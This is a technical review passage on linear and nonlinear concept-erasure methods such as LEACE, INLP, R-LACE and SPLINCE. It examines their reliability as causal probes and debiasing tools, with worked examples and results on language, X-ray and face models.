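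Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from the LLaMA and Pythia families of language models. They fitted the erasers on about 4 million automatically tagged tokens and tested on another 4 million. The results are in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode one byte of text, so lower is better. The last column gives the score of a baseline that ignores context and predicts each token from its overall frequency.

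| Model | Unedited | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Frequency baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

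Belrose and colleagues see the contrast with random erasure as strong evidence that these models rely on linearly encoded part of speech. They attribute SAL's larger effect to collateral damage, and note that an experiment using only SAL would have overestimated the importance of part of speech.

The same doubt applies to LEACE. A model that had lost all information about context could still predict tokens by frequency and score 2.66 bits. Pythia 6.9B scored 3.57 after scrubbing, so lost information cannot explain at least 0.91 bits of the rise. The most likely cause is that the later layers received vectors unlike any in training and turned them into confident wrong predictions. LLaMA stayed below the score it would get from token frequencies alone, so lost information could account for its whole rise, but some of it may have the same cause as Pythia's.

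The random control is a weak check on this. A few random directions, out of hundreds or thousands, usually contain little of the variance in the vectors, and the directions that separate nouns from verbs probably contain much more. A stricter control would remove random directions that contain the same total variance as the noun-verb directions.

Comparisons with random directions are still common. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses them to study directions that change how much risk a chat model takes or reports taking. It counts an effect only if it lies more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random directions. The directions that changed behaviour were almost unrelated to those that changed self-reports. Removing either kind left the other with 92 to 102% of its effect.

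### False positives from correlated concepts

A model can fail after a concept is erased even if it never used that concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, using classifiers they had built not to rely on a particular concept. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never" and "nobody", which are common in contradictions. To keep the classifier from relying on these words, the researchers trained it on examples that either all contained negation words or all lacked them.

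They then ran INLP on data in which negation and contradiction were correlated to varying degrees, leaving the classifier unchanged. Accuracy fell to chance whenever the two were correlated. On two Twitter tasks, where the concepts were the writer's gender and race, it fell below 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would have concluded that all these classifiers relied on the concept.

This happens because of how INLP finds its directions. Suppose some coordinates encode the concept perfectly and others encode only the task. A probe could ignore the task coordinates without losing accuracy, but an SVM gives them some weight if they help separate the points nearest the boundary, because that widens the gap between the classes. INLP then removes part of the task information and mixes the concept into what remains.

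This mixing can even make a classifier start to depend on the concept. In a synthetic task, Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to detect number words and used sentence length as the concept, with the two labels agreeing 80% of the time. After seven rounds of INLP, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

Ravfogel, the lead author of INLP, agreed in a forum comment that such cases exist but said that the methods work in practice. LEACE avoids this fault because it trains no probe. The following calculation, which is original to this report, shows that LEACE can still produce false positives.

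Let $X = (Z, T)$, where the concept $Z$ and the task label $T$ are each +1 or −1 with equal chance and have a correlation of 0.6, so they agree 80% of the time. The model's score for $T$ is simply the second coordinate, and it ignores $Z$ entirely. The cross-covariance with $Z$ is (1, 0.6), and LEACE gives

$$r(X) = (Z, T) - Z\,(1,\; 0.6) = (0,\; T - 0.6Z).$$

Before the edit, the logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-1}) = 0.313$. Afterwards it is

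$$0.8\,\log(1+e^{-0.4}) + 0.2\,\log(1+e^{-1.6}) = 0.447.$$

So the loss rises by 43% even though the model never used the concept. Accuracy stays at 100% here because $T - 0.6Z$ always has the same sign as $T$. In a model that chooses between closely matched options, a similar change could alter the answers.

Neither control detects the error. In the gold-label control, the retrained output layer can add $0.6Z$ back and recover $T$ exactly. The random-direction control also passes if the model has many other coordinates. For example, if there are 766 more coordinates, all independent, with variance 1 and no effect on the output, removing one random direction raises the loss by less than 0.001 on average.

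Any eraser that linearly guards $Z$ has to alter $T$, because $T$ predicts $Z$ with 80% accuracy. One remedy is to fit LEACE on a balanced sample, in which $Z$ and $T$ are independent. The cross-covariance is then (1, 0), so LEACE deletes the first coordinate and does not change the model's output.

Balancing isn't possible in the BERT experiments because the task label is the word itself, which largely determines its part of speech. This overlap may also explain the damage to function words. A few words, such as "the" and "a", account for most uses of determiners, so the average determiner vector is close to the vectors for those words. Erasing the average difference between determiners and other words therefore also erases much of what identifies "the".

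### Protecting the task label

SPLINCE, the task-preserving projection from *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, addresses this problem by adding a second condition to the one LEACE meets:

$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0, \qquad P\,\Sigma_{XT} = \Sigma_{XT}.$$

In the example, this changes the second coordinate to $(T - 0.6Z)/0.64$, and the loss becomes 0.359, so SPLINCE removes about two-thirds of the false effect. The benefit depends on keeping the output layer fixed, because LEACE and SPLINCE both leave only multiples of $T - 0.6Z$. A layer retrained without regularization would make the same predictions from either.

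A more serious drawback of SPLINCE as a causal test is that it can hide real reliance on a concept. A model that has the same representation and predicts $T$ by reading only $Z$ has a loss of 0.513. LEACE sets the first coordinate to zero and raises the loss to 0.693, which correctly reveals the reliance. SPLINCE instead replaces the first coordinate with $0.9375\,(T - 0.6Z)$, and the loss falls to 0.459 even though the model relies only on $Z$. This is useful in debiasing, where the aim is to preserve task performance, but misleading in a test of what the model used.

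SPLINCE also requires a task with few classes. Word prediction has tens of thousands of classes, and preserving the covariance with every word would probably leave no direction to remove.

### Removing a value or changing it

An alternative to erasing a concept is to change its value, for example by editing the vector for a singular noun so that it encodes a plural. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of edit on BERT. The model had to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The edits targeted the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and were supposed to leave the number of the nearer noun, "keys", unchanged.

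Separate probes, trained on data in which the two nouns' grammatical numbers were independent, measured the results. Completeness measures how close the probe's output for the concept is to the intended output. After a removal, the intended output is an even split between singular and plural. Selectivity measures how little the probe's output for the other noun changes. Both run from 0 to 1, and reliability is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

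| Final-layer edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (changes the value) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| INLP (removes it) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE (removes it) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes each vector to the opposite side of their boundaries. It beats INLP only on completeness, and it disturbs the other noun slightly more. At layers 1 to 9, nonlinear edits that change the concept's value were the most reliable. Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE.

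One possible explanation for the weakness of removal is that the probes had never seen vectors like the ones it produces. "The boy" has a plural version, but no English sentence has a subject without number. If a probe gives confident but random answers on these unfamiliar vectors, the completeness score is low even when no information about number is left. The scores therefore don't show how much of the concept BERT could still use.

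Some newer methods change the value without training a probe for the edit. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses gradients from the model's output layer to choose the change.

The lack of an "absent" value also limits which concepts erasure can test. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of synthetic texts that let them measure a concept's effect directly. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote each text from a list of concept values, an outline and some details about the author. The researchers then changed one concept, updated any others that depended on it, and had GPT-4o rewrite the text from the same outline and details. The difference between a model's outputs on the two texts gives the true effect, which an explanation method has to estimate.

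They used LEACE on only one of their three datasets, in which a model diagnoses diseases from posts about symptoms. Erasing "headache" has a clear meaning there because a patient can have no headache. The other two datasets, on job applications and violence against nurses, include concepts such as age and race, which a person can't lack.

Even on symptoms, LEACE did poorly. Its average error was 0.65, compared with 0.36 for the best method, which looks for a similar real text with the other value of the concept. LEACE put pairs of changes in the right order 46% of the time and the best method 75%, where guessing would be right about half the time. The comparison is inexact because the LEACE averages leave out GPT-4o. LEACE may have done poorly partly because the concepts are correlated. In this dataset the disease determines the symptoms, so symptoms of the same disease tend to occur together,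 and erasing one also removes some information about the others. LEACE did better at ranking symptoms across the whole dataset. For DeBERTa, one of the models tested, two of the three symptoms LEACE ranked highest were among the three with the largest true effects.

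## Debiasing with linear erasure, and the information it leaves behind

Debiasing usually involves training a new classifier on the edited vectors, and that classifier can learn from any information the edit left behind. The standard test uses short biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected from the web in 2019, each labeled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. BERT turns each biography into a vector, and a logistic regression classifier predicts the profession from it. Researchers then erase gender from the vectors and check whether the classifier treats men and women more alike.

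They measure this with the true positive rate (TPR) gap. If the classifier recognizes 80% of female nurses but only 60% of male nurses, the gap for nurses is 0.2. For a profession $y$ and the classifier's prediction $\hat Y$,

$$\mathrm{Gap}_y = \Pr(\hat Y = y \mid Y = y,\ \text{female}) - \Pr(\hat Y = y \mid Y = y,\ \text{male}).$$

The overall gap is the root mean square of the 28 values, so gaps in opposite directions do not cancel out.

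Ravfogel and colleagues ran the test with INLP in *Null It Out* and with R-LACE in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. Belrose and colleagues ran it with LEACE.

| Paper | Eraser | Profession classifier | Accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Null It Out* | INLP, 300 rounds | retrained | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| *LEACE* | LEACE | original | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 |
| *LEACE* | LEACE | retrained | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 |
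| *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* | R-LACE, 1 direction | retrained | 79.1% → 78.9% | 0.145 → 0.109 |
| *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* | INLP, 100 directions | retrained | 79.1% → 71.9% | 0.145 → 0.099 |

The setups differ, so rows from different papers are not comparable. Before any erasure, the gap ranges from 0.145 to 0.198, and that spread is larger than the 0.036 reduction from R-LACE.

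LEACE cut the gap by more than half, but apparently only when the profession classifier kept the weights it had learned from unedited vectors. When Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, its accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap disappeared. Erasing gender and then training a classifier in the usual way should give a result like the retrained one.

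INLP kept the gap at 0.095 even with retraining, but it removed far more of the representation and lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. In a version of the test that used summed word vectors instead of BERT, INLP reduced the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women from 0.896 to 0.425. That is lower than the 0.71 that De-Arteaga and colleagues found after deleting all names and pronouns from the biographies.

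The R-LACE experiments also show that the TPR gap depends only loosely on whether a classifier can predict gender from the vectors. After BERT was fine-tuned on the profession task, removing one direction with R-LACE cut linear accuracy on gender from 97% to 55%. The TPR gap fell only from 0.123 to 0.117, less than the variation between runs. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the connection between gender accuracy and the TPR gap is "not clear cut".

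### Gender within professions

The connection is loose partly because the TPR gap compares men and women in the same profession, while linear guardedness only makes their averages equal over the whole dataset. Equal overall averages can even force a classifier to treat men and women in the same profession differently.

Suppose a dataset contains only nurses and surgeons, and 80% of the women but 20% of the men are nurses. A fair linear score might average 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, whatever their gender. It would then average 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, which linear guardedness forbids. In general, let $d$ be the difference in average score between nurses and surgeons, the same for both genders, and let $\beta$ be the share of women who are nurses minus the share of men. If $m_w$ and $m_m$ are the average scores of female and male surgeons, equal overall averages require

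$$m_w - m_m = -\beta d.$$

Here $\beta$ is 0.6, so women must score 0.6 lower than men in the same profession, and a classifier will tend to miss female nurses. Erasure can narrow the gap in practice because the original classifier usually has the opposite bias. With 28 professions, the shares of women and men in any one profession probably differ much less than in this example, which keeps the forced shift small.

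INLP lowers accuracy more when the erased attribute is more strongly associated with the label. In another experiment in *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues predicted whether tweets were happy or sad while erasing the writer's dialect, which was either African American or Standard American English. When the two dialects were equally common among happy tweets, INLP lowered accuracy from 76% to 75% and the TPR gap from 0.19 to 0.16. When 80% of happy tweets were in African American English, the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Some of the original 84% came from relying on dialect, but 67% is also well below the classifier's accuracy when dialect didn't help, which suggests that INLP removed information about sentiment too.

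For both experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues used a variant of INLP that targets gender or dialect within each class. In each round, they trained the concept classifier only on examples from one randomly chosen class, such as nurses. This may partly explain why INLP's gap stayed low after retraining and LEACE's did not.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that when the concept and the task are associated, any edit that guards the concept overall and keeps a linear signal about the task must leak the concept within at least one task class. The paper tests this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase is the presence of a chest tube, which shows that the patient has had treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

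The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, for vectors from the X-ray model RAD-DINO. TC-LEACE, the paper's own variant, removes the covariance with the concept separately within each diagnosis. For chest tubes, the scores come from the better of a linear classifier and a small neural network.

| What the classifier predicts | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
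| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, diagnosis known | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After LEACE, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. An auditor who looked only at the overall AUROC of 0.804 could miss this, because the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. LEACE also made collapsed lungs harder for a linear classifier to detect in patients with a tube than in those without one, as the equation predicts. TC-LEACE avoided most of the damage to the diagnosis but left the tube about as detectable within each diagnosis. The X-ray evidence comes from a single pair of labels, and only 170 images show a tube without a collapsed lung.

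The paper also tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, using four image models. After LEACE, the average AUROC within task classes was still between 0.860 and 0.900, and 92 to 97% of the original advantage over chance remained. Linear classifiers could recover little of the surviving information, so most of it was nonlinear. For CLIP, one of the four models, a linear classifier given the task label reached an AUROC of only 0.579.

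### What nonlinear classifiers can still read

Nonlinear classifiers can also recover gender information from word vectors after linear erasure. After INLP had reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to chance on GloVe vectors, a neural network with one hidden layer still predicted the gender leaning of words with 85.0% accuracy. After R-LACE, a similar network and a nonlinear SVM both scored above 90%.

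A single failed attack is weak evidence that the information is gone. In *Null It Out*, a nonlinear SVM scored no better than chance after INLP. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) repeated the experiment, and the same kind of SVM scored 94.4%. A different number of INLP rounds or different SVM settings may explain the discrepancy.

One place a concept can survive is in how widely the vectors are spread. Suppose two classes are equally common and a coordinate follows a normal distribution with mean 0 in both, but with variance 1 in class A and 4 in class B. The averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing. Values far from zero are still more likely to come from class B. The two classes are equally likely where

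$$e^{-x^2/2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-x^2/8}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |x| = \sqrt{\tfrac{8}{3}\ln 2} \approx 1.36.$$

Guessing B whenever $|x|$ exceeds 1.36 is right for 83% of class A and 50% of class B, or about 66% overall.

Even a linear classifier can beat chance here. Guessing B only when $x$ itself exceeds 1.36 is right for 91% of class A and 25% of class B, or about 58% overall. This doesn't contradict the equal-means theorem, which covers convex losses but not accuracy. A convex loss heavily penalizes linear scores that are far off on the wrong side. Class B has as many extreme values on the left as on the right, so any reduction in loss on one side is offset by an increase on the other.

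Later layers of a network can turn this difference in spread back into a difference in averages. Most networks use an operation like ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, a single layer can compute $|x|$, which averages 0.80 in class A and 1.60 in class B. A linear classifier can then predict the concept again.

If a causal test applies LEACE at one layer and finds no effect, the model may still use the concept in nonlinear form. Concept scrubbing reduces this problem by erasing the concept at the input of every block of layers. But each block contains nonlinear steps, so the concept can affect other features before the next erasure removes it.

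Real models may use the shape of a class as well as its average, but the evidence is slight. It comes from a reader's comment on a 2026 post by d_model, a group that trains AI agents to do interpretability research. Working with ESM-2, a protein language model, the commenter first removed the difference in averages between types of protein structure. A further edit aimed at the shape of the classes then lowered the likelihood of the correct amino acid by 2%. The effect is small, and the commenter mentions no random edit for comparison.

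### Leakage through a linear output layer

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, found that when a classifier has more than two classes, its predictions can reveal a concept that was linearly erased from its input. The class scores are linear functions of the input vector, but the classifier then turns them into probabilities with a softmax, which is nonlinear, and picks the class with the highest. This undermines one argument for linear erasure, which was that a classifier's last layer is linear and so cannot use a concept that no linear classifier can read.

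Their example has the same layout as four points from the first section that meet the convex-loss standard, with concept class A at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and class B at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Suppose a classifier chooses among four professions, with weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Each point gets its highest score from the profession whose weights lie in the same quadrant. Anyone who sees the predicted profession can therefore tell which quadrant the point is in, and so which concept class it belongs to.

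Ravfogel and colleagues prove that such a classifier exists whenever flat boundaries can divide the space into regions that each contain only one concept class. They don't show that ordinary training on a real task would produce one. The possibility matters for both uses of erasure because the biographies test has 28 classes and word prediction has tens of thousands. Even when amnesic probing edits the vectors right before BERT's output layer, that layer could in principle still use the remaining part-of-speech information.

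If the vectors guard a binary concept, a classifier with only two output classes provably cannot leak it through its decisions. The proof measures guardedness by the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions, a standard that LEACE doesn't guarantee. In the unequal-variance example, a two-class decision with its threshold at 1.36 still matches the concept 58% of the time.

### Attempts to erase nonlinear information

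A next step is to run a linear eraser on nonlinear features. A kernel makes this practical because it is a formula that gives the dot product of two vectors' nonlinear features, such as products of coordinates, without computing the features themselves. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) applied the R-LACE game to approximations of such features, then trained a neural network to make the corresponding edit to the original vectors.

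On GloVe, kernel erasure reduced the accuracy of gender classifiers that used the same kernel and settings from above 99% to an average of 59% for polynomial kernels and 69% for Gaussian ones. But a polynomial classifier with different settings scored 98%, and a small neural network scored 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used. Each kernel defines its own set of features, and removing gender from one set leaves it readable in others.

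Iskander and colleagues replaced the kernel with neural networks. Their method, Iterative Gradient-Based Projection, follows the same loop as INLP but trains a small network in each round and moves every vector towards the network's decision boundary. A Gaussian-kernel SVM then recovered gender from GloVe with 69.9% accuracy, which is still well above chance but much lower than the 92.5% after R-LACE and 96.2% after kernel erasure.

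Stronger protection tends to remove other information too. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) introduces LEOPARD, which looks for a projection that makes the whole distribution of vectors similar across classes, not just their averages. The concept becomes steadily harder to recover as the projection keeps fewer dimensions.

The best results on the biographies come from Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train an encoder that compresses each vector into a new one, and a decoder that reconstructs the original from the new vector and the gender label. Because the decoder already has the label, the new vector doesn't have to contain gender, and training penalizes any statistical dependence between the two. At a given level of gender leakage, profession predictions from the new vectors were more accurate than those from the vectors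 of any competing method they tested, including one that trains on profession labels.

Simai and colleagues prove that the method erases the concept completely and preserves everything else under three assumptions: the decoder rebuilds every vector perfectly, the new vectors are fully independent of the concept, and everything worth keeping is also independent of the concept. The third assumption is false for the biographies, since profession and gender are correlated. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that vectors fully independent of gender overall must still leak it within professions if they carry information about a profession more common in one gender.

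Oracle LEACE, the version described earlier, uses the true label at the time of the edit and subtracts what that label predicts. If a binary concept's classes are equally common, this moves each class halfway towards the other. EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, warns that the edit can add nonlinear information about the concept.

For example, suppose a coordinate is either 0 or 1. It equals 1 for 60% of class A and 40% of class B, so the best possible guess about the class is right 60% of the time. Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.1 from every value in class A and adds 0.1 to every value in class B. Both classes now average 0.5, but class A has only the values −0.1 and 0.9, and class B only 0.1 and 1.1, so a nonlinear classifier can identify the class every time.

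In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on data edited this way often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* found the same problem with a method for medical images that makes essentially the same edit. When given the diagnosis, a neural network detected chest tubes better from the edited vectors than from the unedited ones, by 0.066 to 0.142 in AUROC. Ordinary LEACE cannot add information this way because it applies the same function to every vector, whatever the label. EleutherAI considers the oracle version most useful for editing a model whose weights stay fixed, since such a model cannot learn to use the traces.

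In 2026, d_model had AI agents invent new erasure algorithms under the same experimental constraints as existing ones. It reports that the new algorithms beat LEACE against nonlinear probes with equally small edits. The announcement doesn't give the margin, and LEACE is easy to beat on this measure because it wasn't designed to stop nonlinear probes.

It is unclear how far such methods can go. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the concept in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to remove something that no feasible probe could detect.
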